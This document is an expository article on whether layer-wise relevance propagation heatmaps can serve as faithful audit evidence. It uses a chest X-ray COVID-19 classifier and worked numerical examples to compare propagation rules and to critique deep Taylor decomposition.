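# Relevance propagation as audit evidence: how faithful and reliable are its attributions?

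## What a relevance map is asked to show

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining the output of a neural network. It starts from the score that the network gave to one answer and passes that score backward, layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that produced it, until every input feature has a share, called its relevance. The total stays roughly constant from layer to layer. In an example from *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, a neuron that holds 10 units of relevance may pass 5, 2 and 3 to the three neurons below it, but not 5, 2 and 4. For an image, the features are pixels, and software usually draws their relevance as a heatmap, called a relevance map. LRP belongs to a larger group of attribution methods. An attribution is a score for how much an input feature contributed to one output of a model.

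An audit here means an examination of a model by someone who must support a stated conclusion with evidence. Suppose an auditor has to state whether a chest X-ray classifier is fit for use at a new hospital. The classifier has labelled one radiograph positive for COVID-19, and the auditor has the relevance map for that output. Some of the colour lies over the lungs, and some lies over a small marker that a technician placed in the corner to tell the patient's left side from the right. The auditor needs to know whether the output depended on the lungs or on the marker.

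The worry is realistic because hospitals differ in both their markers and their patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, found pneumonia in 34.2% of radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an area under the curve of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network that detects the hospital can therefore score well on such data without detecting any disease. A feature that predicts the label in the data at hand, but not for the reason the user assumes, is called a shortcut, or Clever Hans feature.

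### From pixels to a score

A neural network computes its output in layers. In *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu (2026) trained one small enough to describe in full. Its input is an X-ray of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. Two layers of small filters, each followed by a step that keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block, turn these into 6,272 numbers. A layer of 128 neurons combines them, and the last layer outputs one number each for normal, pneumonia and COVID-19.

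Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight set in training and adds up the products, usually with a constant. In every layer but the last, it then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In the last layer, the raw sum for a class is the logit, which a further function converts into a probability. An attribution usually divides up a logit.

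Strip all this down to one neuron with two inputs and no ReLU:

f = 3·x1 − x2

At x = (2, 1) the output is 6 − 1 = 5, so x1 contributes 6 and x2 contributes −1. One can also ask what happens without each feature. The leave-one-out effect is the output on the full input minus the output with one feature removed, and if removal means setting the feature to zero, the effects are

f(2, 1) − f(0, 1) = 5 − (−1) = 6

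f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) = 5 − 6 = −1

These are the same two numbers, and they add up to the output. Only the meaning of "removed" is left to dispute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, calls the point of comparison the reference. If the reference value of x1 were 1 instead of 0, its effect would shrink from 6 to 3. On a radiograph, a zero is a black pixel, so setting a corner marker to zero leaves a black square, which is not the same as a radiograph without a marker.

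With the ReLU back in place, g = ReLU(3·x1 − x2). At (2, 1) the output is still 5, and the two terms of the sum are still 6 and −1. But without x1 the sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the leave-one-out effect of x1 is 5. The effect of x2 is still −1, so the two effects add up to 4, one less than the output. Both pairs of numbers are correct, because 6 is what x1 contributes to the sum and 5 is how much the output falls when x1 is removed.

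A single ReLU can make the two notions differ, and a deep network has thousands. An auditor's question "how much did the marker matter?" is therefore ambiguous. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap is meaningful only together with them. In LRP, the main assumption is the rule for dividing a neuron's relevance.

### Faithfulness, and what it is not

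An attribution is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, and plausible if it agrees with what a human expert would point to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction for language models after finding that many papers did not say which of the two they were evaluating. The worst case they describe is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made it.

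A map can look plausible without being faithful to the model, or the reverse. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) gives an example of the reverse, in which the map looks wrong because the model is wrong. The researchers trained networks on COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative radiographs from separate sources, as many published systems had done, and computed attributions with Expected Gradients, not LRP. The maps often highlighted the side markers, image edges and diaphragm, where radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19. To check whether the maps were at fault, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the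 same size rarely had as large an effect, so on those images the maps were right to highlight the markers.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to 100% accuracy on images designed so that objects at the centre and objects at the edge would both determine the label. The network used only the objects at the edge. A map that marked both groups would be plausible, because it would match what the designers of the data expected, but it would be unfaithful to the network. The X-ray equivalent is a map that highlights the lungs when the output depends on the marker. For an auditor, this is the more dangerous of the two failures, because nothing about such a map gives a reason to check it further.

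Expert approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Scores computed against expert markings cannot measure faithfulness either. Hathalia and colleagues compared LRP rules by how much the relevance map overlapped the outline of the lungs, and the best overlap was about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. They correctly describe this as anatomical alignment. If their network had learned a shortcut outside the lungs, a faithful rule would have scored worse than an unfaithful one. For finding shortcuts, implausible explanations are the useful ones. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) overstates this point by calling them the "really useful" ones in general, since an implausible map may also just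 be a bad map.

A plausible map also does not show that the diagnosis is correct. A network can depend on the lungs and still misclassify them, and a faithful map of that error would look plausible. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly attributions concentrated on the chest, using three methods other than LRP. For their convolutional network, the main method, Grad-CAM, put about 1.6 times as much attribution on the chest as an even spread would, whether the finding was right or wrong. At the training hospital, this concentration separated right from wrong findings no better than chance (0.484 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), while the model's margin of confidence reached 0.646.

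Stability can also be mistaken for faithfulness. A map is stable if small changes to the input leave it nearly the same. One assumption behind existing tests, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, is that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) puts more weight on stability and argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. But a stable map can be unfaithful. One LRP rule, which Hathalia and colleagues include as a baseline, divides relevance equally among all the neurons that feed a neuron, whatever their weights. Its maps can be highly stable and carry no information about what the network learned. A faithful map can also be unstable. At (1, 2.9), the sum in g is 3 − 2.9, the output is 0.1, and the contributions are 3 and −2.9. At (1, 3.1) the sum is negative, so the output is 0 and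 there is nothing to attribute. The output has changed by only 0.1, but the contribution of x1 has dropped from 3 to 0 because the neuron has switched off. A faithful account of contributions has to show that jump. Instability is therefore a reason to examine a map more closely, but it doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful.

An attribution can be faithful to the model and still mislead readers about the world. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a small model with two features. The first feature is the signal plus some noise, x1 = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x2 = η. The model x1 − x2 recovers z perfectly. With z = 1 and η = 2, the contributions are 3 and −2, so x2 gets a large attribution although by itself it carries no information about z. Such a feature is called a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give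 a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure and not to age, but because blood pressure varies with age, a good model corrects for age. An attribution to age is then faithful to the model, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that age affects the disease.

Haufe and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the phrase "using a feature" altogether. In one of their examples, changing the suppressor in the real world also changes the other feature, and the output stays the same. The phrase is still valid if it means only that changing this entry of the input alone would change the output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reaches a compatible view of another attribution method, Shapley values. It argues that the choice between being true to the model and true to the data depends on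 the application, and an auditor of a classifier needs attributions that are true to the model. The suppressor problem still matters in practice. Relevance outside the lungs may come from a correction for exposure or lighting, so an auditor who calls every such patch a shortcut will sometimes be wrong.

Faithfulness is therefore clearly distinct from related properties, but it still has no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as an open validation problem because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For an auditor, the degree required depends on the claim the explanation is used to support.

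### Three claims an auditor may want

"The model uses the marker" may mean that the marker contributed to this one output. A relevance map can identify the marker as a candidate, which an experiment on the same image can then test. The swap by DeGrave and colleagues is a good example to follow, because the random patches show how much the output moves when any patch of that size changes. Without such a test, the wording should stay tentative. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlight the lower lungs and also monitor wires, tubes and annotations. It says in one place that these last three "possibly" represent reliance on shortcuts, which is all that maps alone can support, but in another that the maps show such reliance.

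The auditor may instead want to claim that the model generally relies on a kind of feature, such as text or background. Supporting that claim takes many inputs and a definition of the feature that someone can apply to all of them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. For pairs of COVID-19-positive radiographs, the similarity came from written annotations that both images contained. A few pairs cannot support a general claim. Stronger evidence for their wider finding comes from a test of the effect on accuracy, using photographs of trucks where BiLRP had traced similarity to a logo in the image corner. When the researchers inserted the logo into every image, so that it no longer helped to tell the classes apart, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

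Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, got a much larger effect by adding the shortcut themselves. They placed geometric shapes in the background of chest X-rays, matched to the diagnosis. A standard classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) of 0.775 with the shapes present, 0.434 without them, and 0.195 when the shapes matched the wrong class. This is strong evidence, obtained without a heatmap, that the classifier generally relied on the shapes. But the test requires knowing which feature to vary, and when the auditor hasn't planted the shortcut, a map may be how they identify that feature.

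The remaining claim, that the model did not use a feature here, needs the most evidence. A blank patch on the map is weak support, because the same information may reach the output by another route. Let x1 stand for the hospital's marker and x2 for some other trace of the hospital, such as image compression, and let h = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1), the output is 1. Removing either feature alone leaves it unchanged, so both leave-one-out effects are zero, but removing both lowers it to 0.

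In real radiographs, many regions can reveal the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. The metal marker was especially influential, but when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Because the network was trained for this task, the result shows what information is available, not what a pneumonia classifier does with it. Still, it means that a relevance map with nothing over the marker does not rule out the use of hospital identity.

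The claim that a model does not use a piece of information is easier to support when the auditor states it narrowly. If the claim covers only the pixels of one marker, swapping markers in and out of a range of images gives a reasonable bound on their effect. A claim that the model does not use the hospital's identity requires ruling out every feature that carries it, alone and in combination, and a certificate for deployment would need this for images in general, not just one. Good results at a second hospital are not enough either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on images from new hospitals, so a shortcut through either could survive an external test.

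## How relevance is passed backward, and what justifies the rules

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and defined it as any calculation that meets a set of constraints. The main constraint is conservation, which means that the total relevance is the same in every layer and equals the output. A neuron that receives shares of relevance from several others adds them up. Two people can apply LRP to the same network and radiograph and get different maps if they choose different rules for dividing relevance.

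Conservation is a weak constraint. Bach and colleagues show this with a counterexample that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the earlier example f = 3·x1 − x2 at (2, 1), the sizes are 6 and 1, so x1 gets 5·6/7 = 4.29 and x2 gets 0.71. These sum to the output of 5, but x2 has positive relevance although it lowers the output. Bach and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many classification problems, because every input's relevance has the same sign as the output. Dividing in proportion to the signed contributions avoids this. A rule therefore needs a justification beyond conservation, and much of the dispute about LRP is over what that justification could be.

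### The main rules

A neuron with relevance R receives each input i, which has activation a_i, through a weight w_i. The input contributes z_i = a_i·w_i, and the neuron's sum z is the total of these contributions plus a constant b, called the bias. A superscript plus means that a negative number is replaced with zero, and a superscript minus means that a positive number is replaced with zero.

| Rule | Share of R that input i receives |
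|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_i / z |
| Epsilon-rule | z_i / (z + ε) if z ≥ 0, z_i / (z − ε) if z < 0 |
| Gamma-rule | a_i·(w_i + γ·w_i⁺) / Σ_j a_j·(w_j + γ·w_j⁺) |
| Alpha-beta-rule | α·z_i⁺ / Σ_j z_j⁺ − β·z_i⁻ / Σ_j z_j⁻, with α − β = 1 |
| Z-plus-rule | z_i⁺ / Σ_j z_j⁺ |
| Bounded-pixel rule (input layer only) | (x_i·w_i − l·w_i⁺ − u·w_i⁻) / Σ_j (x_j·w_j − l·w_j⁺ − u·w_j⁻) |

LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to the contributions, and it becomes erratic when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The contributions of 3 and −2.9 to the neuron in the previous section sum to only 0.1. If the neuron has a relevance of 1, LRP-0 passes 30 to one input and −29 to the other. The epsilon-rule limits this by enlarging the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares are 15 and −14.5, and half of the relevance disappears. The gamma-rule enlarges the positive weights before dividing, and with γ =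 1 the shares are 1.94 and −0.94. The alpha-beta-rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately, which gives 2 and −1 for α = 2 and β = 1. The z-plus-rule is the case α = 1, β = 0, and it gives all the relevance to the input with the positive contribution.

The epsilon- and alpha-beta-rules date from the 2015 paper. The gamma-rule comes from a 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon and others. It is the same as LRP-0 when γ = 0 and approaches the z-plus-rule as γ grows.

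Bach and colleagues write the alpha-beta-rule's condition as α + β = 1 because their β has the opposite sign, so a β value in a methods section is ambiguous without the formula. The rule also breaks conservation at any neuron that has no negative contributions. With α = 2, such a neuron passes on twice the relevance it holds, unless the software handles this case separately.

Biases break conservation too. Suppose the contributions are 2 and 1 and the bias is 3. The sum is 6, so under LRP-0 the two inputs together receive half of the neuron's relevance and the bias absorbs the rest. With a bias of −1, the sum is 2 and the inputs receive one and a half times the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues let the user spread the difference over the inputs, but this adds another choice that affects the map.

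The bounded-pixel rule applies to input pixels with a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value u. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) lists it among the rules of deep Taylor decomposition, the theory discussed below. It mainly affects dark pixels. A pixel with value zero always gets zero relevance under LRP-0, but under the bounded-pixel rule a black pixel with a negative weight gets positive relevance, because a bright pixel in the same place would have lowered the sum. This difference alone can make the two rules produce quite different maps for a radiograph with a large black background.

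### A network worked by hand

A network with one hidden layer is enough to make the rules disagree. Let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

f = 2·h1 + h2

At x = (2, 1), h1 is 1, h2 is 3 and f is 5. There are no biases. h1 contributes 2 to f and h2 contributes 3. Both contributions are positive, so LRP-0, the gamma-rule and the z-plus-rule all give h1 a relevance of 2 and h2 a relevance of 3. The inputs to h2 contribute 2 and 1, so all three rules pass 2 of h2's relevance to x1 and 1 to x2. The rules differ only in how they divide the relevance of h1, because its inputs contribute 2 and −1, which sum to 1.

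LRP-0 passes 2·(2/1) = 4 from h1 to x1 and 2·(−1/1) = −2 to x2. Adding the shares from h2 gives totals of 6 for x1 and −1 for x2. The gamma-rule with γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution, so the terms at h1 become 4 and −1, which sum to 3. The rule then passes 2·4/3 = 2.67 to x1 and −0.67 to x2, for totals of 4.67 and 0.33. The z-plus-rule passes all of h1's relevance to x1, for totals of 4 and 1. If the inputs are pixels that range from 0 to 3, the bounded-pixel rule changes the term for x2 at h1 from −1 to −1 + 3 = 2. This equals the term for x1, so each gets half of h1's relevance, for totals of 3 and 2.

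All of these add up to 5, but the epsilon-rule does not conserve the total. With LRP-0 at the output and ε = 1 in the first layer, the denominator at h1 rises from 1 to 2 and the one at h2 from 3 to 4. Then h1 passes on 2 and −1, half of its relevance, and h2 passes on 1.5 and 0.75, three quarters of its relevance. The inputs receive totals of 3.5 and −0.25, so 1.75 of the original 5 is lost. The loss is greatest at the weakly active neuron, h1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes this damping as the source of the rule's smoother maps. If ε is very large, all relevance disappears.

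| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Gamma-rule, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamma-rule, γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Z-plus-rule | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bounded-pixel rule, inputs from 0 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Epsilon-rule, ε = 1 in the first layer | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The last row comes from rerunning the network with one input set to zero at a time, which gives f(0, 1) = 1 and f(2, 0) = 6. LRP-0 matches the effect of x2 but overstates that of x1, while the z-plus-rule matches the effect of x1 but has the wrong sign for x2. No conserving rule could match both effects, because they add up to 3 and the relevances under such a rule must add up to 5.

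For an auditor, the sign matters more. Suppose x2 is the brightness of a marker on a radiograph and f is the score for COVID-19. Removing the marker raises the score, so the marker counts against the diagnosis. Under the gamma-rule, its relevance is 1 − 2/(1 + 2γ), which changes sign at γ = 0.5. The map therefore shows the marker as evidence against COVID-19 when γ is below 0.5, as evidence for it when γ is above 0.5, and not at all when γ is exactly 0.5.

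Changing one weight gives a worse case. Let f = h1 + h2, with the same hidden neurons. As long as x2 lies between −x1 and x1, it cancels out and f is 2·x1. At (2, 1), LRP-0 gives 4 and 0, which is correct. The z-plus-rule gives 3 and 1, because it counts the positive contribution of x2 to h2 and ignores the negative contribution to h1 that cancels it. A quarter of the relevance therefore goes to a feature that doesn't affect the output anywhere in that range. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that, under certain rules, LRP can give relevance to a feature the model does not depend on. The z-plus-rule also never gives any input negative relevance when the output is positive, a property Bach and colleagues objected to in their counterexample.

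### Gradient times input, and a chosen reference

LRP-0 can be described more simply as gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the network's derivative with respect to that input. At (2, 1) both hidden neurons are on, so near that point the network computes 2·(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 3·x1 − x2. Its derivatives are 3 and −1, and multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 6 and −1, the same numbers as LRP-0.

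LRP-0 and gradient × input agree in every ReLU network, which can be proved layer by layer from the output. Let g_k be the derivative of the output with respect to the activation a_k of neuron k, and suppose that each neuron in some layer has relevance a_k·g_k. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative is 1. LRP-0 passes (a_i·w_ik / z_k)·a_k·g_k from neuron k to neuron i in the layer below. If neuron k is on, its activation a_k equals its sum z_k, so the two cancel and leave a_i·w_ik·g_k. If it is off, its relevance and the derivative through it are both zero. Summing over k therefore gives a_i times the sum of w_ik·g_k over the neurons that are on. That sum is g_i by the chain rule, so neuron i has relevance a_i·g_i, and the same argument applies to each layer down to the input.

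Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace this observation to 2016 work by Shrikumar and others. Sarpong and Commey state it for the epsilon-rule, provided that the network has no biases and the same rule applies in every layer. ε must also be negligible, as the example with ε = 1 shows. The cancellation still works in a network with biases if the bias stays in the denominator, but the attributions then no longer add up to the output.

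Higgs and colleagues compared the rules with gradient times input in a trained network with three hidden layers that forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable model of chaotic motion. Over 500 points, the attributions from the epsilon- and gamma-rules each had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. For the alpha-beta-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, the correlation was 0.68. In the maps they display, they used that rule only in the penultimate layer and the epsilon-rule everywhere else, so changing the rule in one layer can apparently make a clear difference. The study provides little evidence about which attribution is better for an image classifier, but it shows that some LRP maps add hardly anything to what gradient times input provides.

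This equivalence also explains why LRP-0 gives x1 a relevance of 6 when removing x1 lowers the output by only 4. The derivative with respect to x1 is 3 as long as h1 is on. When x1 falls from 2 to 1, the output drops from 5 to 2. At that point h1 switches off, and reducing x1 further to 0 lowers the output by only 1 more. LRP-0 applies the slope at the input all the way to zero.

Zero is thus a reference that the user never chose, and its meaning depends on how the software prepares the image. Higgs and colleagues point out that if preparation subtracts the mean of the data, the hidden reference becomes the average input. For a radiograph prepared this way, zero stands for average brightness rather than black.

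DeepLIFT, a related method, makes the reference explicit. The user picks a reference input, such as zeros or a blurred copy of the image, and the method distributes the difference between the real and reference outputs among the inputs. At each neuron it replaces the derivative with a multiplier, the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its sum. Suppose the reference for the example network is (0, 1), which gives an output of 1. Between the reference and (2, 1), the sum at h1 rises from −1 to 1 while h1 itself rises only from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. At h2 both the sum and the output rise from 1 to 3, so the multiplier is 1. The change of 2 in x1 then contributes 2·(2·1/2 + 1·1) = 4, and x2, which did not change, contributes 0. The total matches the change in output, 5 − 1 = 4, which is also the leave-one-out effect of x1. With zeros as the reference and no biases,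 DeepLIFT again gives 6 and −1.

The auditor of the chest X-ray classifier could choose a reference image that is the same radiograph with the marker replaced by ordinary background. All of the attribution would then fall on the marker's pixels, and its total would equal the change in the score. But the auditor could get that total without any attribution method, by running the network on both images and comparing the scores, so DeepLIFT would add only the way the total is divided among the pixels.

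### Different rules at different depths

Applying LRP-0 at every layer is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so it has the gradient's faults. The 2019 overview of LRP, quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, describes a deep network's gradient as noisy even where the output is accurate. The z-plus-rule gives cleaner maps, but it discards negative contributions, and in deep networks it can lose information about which class the map explains, as a later section discusses. Many users therefore combine rules into a composite.

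In a typical image classifier, the lower layers are convolutional, so each neuron receives input from a small patch, and the upper layers are fully connected, so each neuron receives input from the entire layer below. In 2020, Kohlbrenner and others proposed a composite that uses the z-plus-rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones. LRP-0 takes the signs of the contributions into account in the upper layers, where the network compares the evidence for different classes. The z-plus-rule, which uses only positive contributions, spreads relevance within small patches in the lower layers. According to Sixt and Landgraf, this worked better than the z-plus-rule alone, and the map did change with the class. They add that the composite relies on the lower layers of convolutional networks mixing little information from distant parts of the image. It may not work in a network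 whose lower layers mix more.

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses the epsilon-rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected classification layer and the alpha-beta-rule in the convolutional layers. In the example above, ε = 1 removed a third of the relevance. In this study, it doesn't affect the final map if the map explains a single output, because all the shares in the last layer then have the same denominator. Adding ε shrinks every share by the same factor, and the study removes this factor when it rescales its maps to lie between −1 and 1. In a lower layer, each neuron has its own denominator and the same ε would change the pattern, so the effect of ε depends on the layer.

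The order of the rules is not settled either. Sarpong and Commey assign the gamma-rule to the upper layers of deep classifiers, and Higgs and colleagues used it in the penultimate layer, whereas the two image composites just described favour positive contributions in the lower layers. Someone else could not reproduce the map from an audit record that lists the method only as "LRP" or even "LRP composite".

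### From conservation to root points

Many rules conserve relevance, and deep Taylor decomposition is the main attempt to justify choosing one over the others. It builds on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at some point plus the slope there times the distance from that point.

Bach and colleagues first considered expanding the whole network at once. They looked for a root point, an input close to the real one at which the output is exactly zero, and gave each pixel its difference from the root point times the derivative at that point. A zero output was taken to mean that the classifier is undecided, so the attribution was meant to explain what moved it away from indecision. But the nearest root point may look identical to the original image, which makes the differences tiny and uninformative. Searching along a straight line towards an image of another class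 probably passes through inputs that resemble no real image. Part of LRP's appeal in 2015 was that it avoids these difficulties, because it needs no second input.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon et al., 2015) reintroduced root points in a more manageable form, replacing the intractable expansion of the whole network with a simple one for each neuron. The argument for a rule, set out as premises, is roughly as follows.

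1. The quantity to explain is the output score, and a score of zero is the right point of comparison.
2. The relevance of each neuron is its activation times a positive constant, so it is zero where the activation is zero.
3. Each neuron has a root point at which its relevance is zero, and the expansion around that point is exact because a ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is on.
4. Among the possible root points, some are better than others, because they are close to the actual input or because the layer could actually receive them.

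The first three premises imply that a neuron passes on all of its relevance, which is conservation. The fourth is supposed to determine how that relevance is divided.

The derivation itself is short. Start at the neuron's actual input x and move away from it along some direction v until the sum z reaches zero. Each unit of movement lowers the sum by Σ_j w_j·v_j, so the distance needed is t = z / Σ_j w_j·v_j. Along the way, input i changes by t·v_i, which accounts for w_i·t·v_i of the neuron's activation. The share of input i is therefore

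w_i·v_i / Σ_j w_j·v_j

and each direction v gives a rule. To get the z-plus-rule, let v_i equal the activation a_i where the weight is positive and 0 where it is negative. Each term w_i·v_i is then the positive contribution z_i⁺, and the formula turns into the one in the table. In words, the root point is the actual input with its positively weighted activations scaled down until the neuron is just off. If the bias is not positive, this never requires an activation below zero, so the root point is something that a preceding ReLU layer could produce in principle. This is the reason Sixt and Landgraf report for preferring the rule in hidden layers. Other directions lead to the gamma-rule, the bounded-pixel rule and a further one called the w²-rule, which moves to the nearest root point and divides relevance by the squares of the weights.

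The neuron h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) makes the choice visible. Its sum is zero wherever x1 = x2, so every point (s, s) is a root point. Moving from (2, 1) to (s, s) gives x1 a share of 2 − s and x2 a share of s − 1. With the division of h2 left as before, the relevance in the whole network is

x1: 6 − 2s

x2: 2s − 1

LRP-0 corresponds to s = 0, the gamma-rule with γ = 1 to s = 2/3, the z-plus-rule to s = 1 and the bounded-pixel rule to s = 1.5. The rules in the earlier table disagree only because they use different values of s. Each rule compares h1 with a different imaginary input, the root point. This point serves as a reference, but every neuron has its own and the user usually doesn't see it.

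### Objections to the derivation

The fourth premise is the most obviously weak. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 3, then s can be anything from 0 to 3, and the relevance of x2 can be anything from −1 to 5. Choosing the root nearest the input narrows the options, but the closest root of h1 is (1.5, 1.5), which supports the w²-rule and not the z-plus-rule. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to pick root points or rules. They contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only attributions that satisfy a particular set of four axioms; no comparable result singles out an LRP rule.

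Their objection to the third premise concerns the linear regions of a ReLU network, each a connected set of inputs over which the gradient stays the same. The first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the actual input, or on its edge. The example network meets this condition, since the region around (2, 1) contains everything with x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 0, and the root points used above lie on its edge. In a deep network the regions are tiny, and their number can grow exponentially with depth. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the admissible region. The rules do not ensure that a root point stays inside it.

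Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a network with three layers and ten inputs. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at the root points. None of the four rules they tried (LRP-0, the gamma-rule, the w²-rule and the z-plus-rule) kept all of its root points in the right region. Some root points left the network's output unchanged, so they could not explain that output. The network was untrained, with random weights. As they say, that is acceptable for refuting a general claim, but the test doesn't estimate how often or how badly the expansion fails in a trained classifier. They expect deeper networks to do worse because those have more regions.

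Montavon and colleagues' remedy was to keep the biases at or below zero so that an all-zero input is always a root point. Sixt and Landgraf give a counterexample with a bias of −1. The neuron is off at the all-zero input, so its output is zero as required, but its slope is also zero. This input is in a different linear region from any input that turns the neuron on, so an expansion around it cannot explain the neuron's output when it is on.

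The second premise fails in the example network if we add another layer beneath it. Under the z-plus-rule, x1 receives all of h1's relevance and its part of h2's, which comes to 2·(x1 − x2) + x1 = 3·x1 − 2·x2. At (2, 1) this is 4, or 2 times x1. If x2 rises to 1.5 while x1 stays at 2, the relevance of x1 falls to 3, or 1.5 times x1. The supposed constant therefore depends on x2, but the rule still treats it as fixed when passing relevance further down. Sixt and Landgraf say that a constant could hold locally at best, and only if the root points stay in the right region.

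Sixt and Landgraf consider two cases in which the expansion is carried out properly. If the root points stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the layer-by-layer expansion reduces to the gradient of the whole network times the input's difference from the root point. With zero as the root point, this is gradient times input again, although deep Taylor decomposition was meant to be steadier than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, as they do under the z-plus-rule, the result also depends on how they move. Since the theory does not limit that movement, a suitable choice could justify any attribution. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the linear regions, but the expansion would then need higher derivatives at each layer, and nobody knows how a long chain of those behaves.

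The first premise has received less attention, but it also matters for diagnosis. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier with one score and a threshold at zero, so a score of zero means indecision. But in a network with separate logits for normal, pneumonia and COVID-19, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes how much relevance LRP distributes for COVID-19. A map of the COVID-19 logit therefore explains that logit's value, but may not explain why the network preferred COVID-19 to pneumonia.

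These objections weaken the derivation more than they weaken any particular map. "Any explanation can be justified" applies to the theory before the user has picked the root points. Once the user has fixed the z-plus-rule, its result is determinate and might be faithful for a given network, but the derivation is no reason to believe that it is. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview that cites LRP's theoretical underpinning as grounds for calling it trustworthy. On their evidence, an auditor should not accept that argument.

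### Judging the rules by tests

Defenders of LRP have an answer that does not depend on root points. Bach and colleagues defined the method without them and treated a layer-wise Taylor expansion as just one way to approximate it. On this view, users should choose a propagation rule by how well its maps do in tests. The composites were largely developed this way. Sarpong and Commey describe them as empirically more faithful than any single rule, and Arras and others reported in 2022 that the z-plus-rule was particularly good at highlighting the right objects in artificial scenes.

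This position is reasonable, and probably the only one left for the rules that depart from the gradient, but it depends on what the tests measure. The 2019 overview advises users to inspect the network's layers and also to ask people "what kind of explanation is most understandable" to them. The second criterion selects for plausibility, not faithfulness. The success with artificial scenes is also inconclusive. When Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment, the maps still highlighted the right object but hardly changed when computed for a wrong answer instead.

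A test result also applies only to the rule, settings and kind of network tested. In the example network, a γ of 0.4 and a γ of 0.6 give x2 opposite signs, so an auditor could not use evidence for "the gamma-rule" in general to decide which sign to believe. If the auditor tries several rules on the classifier under examination and keeps the map that best fits their suspicion, no earlier test supports that map. Fixing the composite and its settings before looking at any maps prevents this, but the chosen composite may still not be faithful to that classifier.

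## Relevance propagation in transformers and language models

The rules described so far divide a neuron's relevance among the terms of a weighted sum whose weights are the same for every input. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers, also multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and they rescale their activations in every layer. Those rules cover neither operation. The chest X-ray classifier would also be affected if it is a vision transformer, which cuts the radiograph into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

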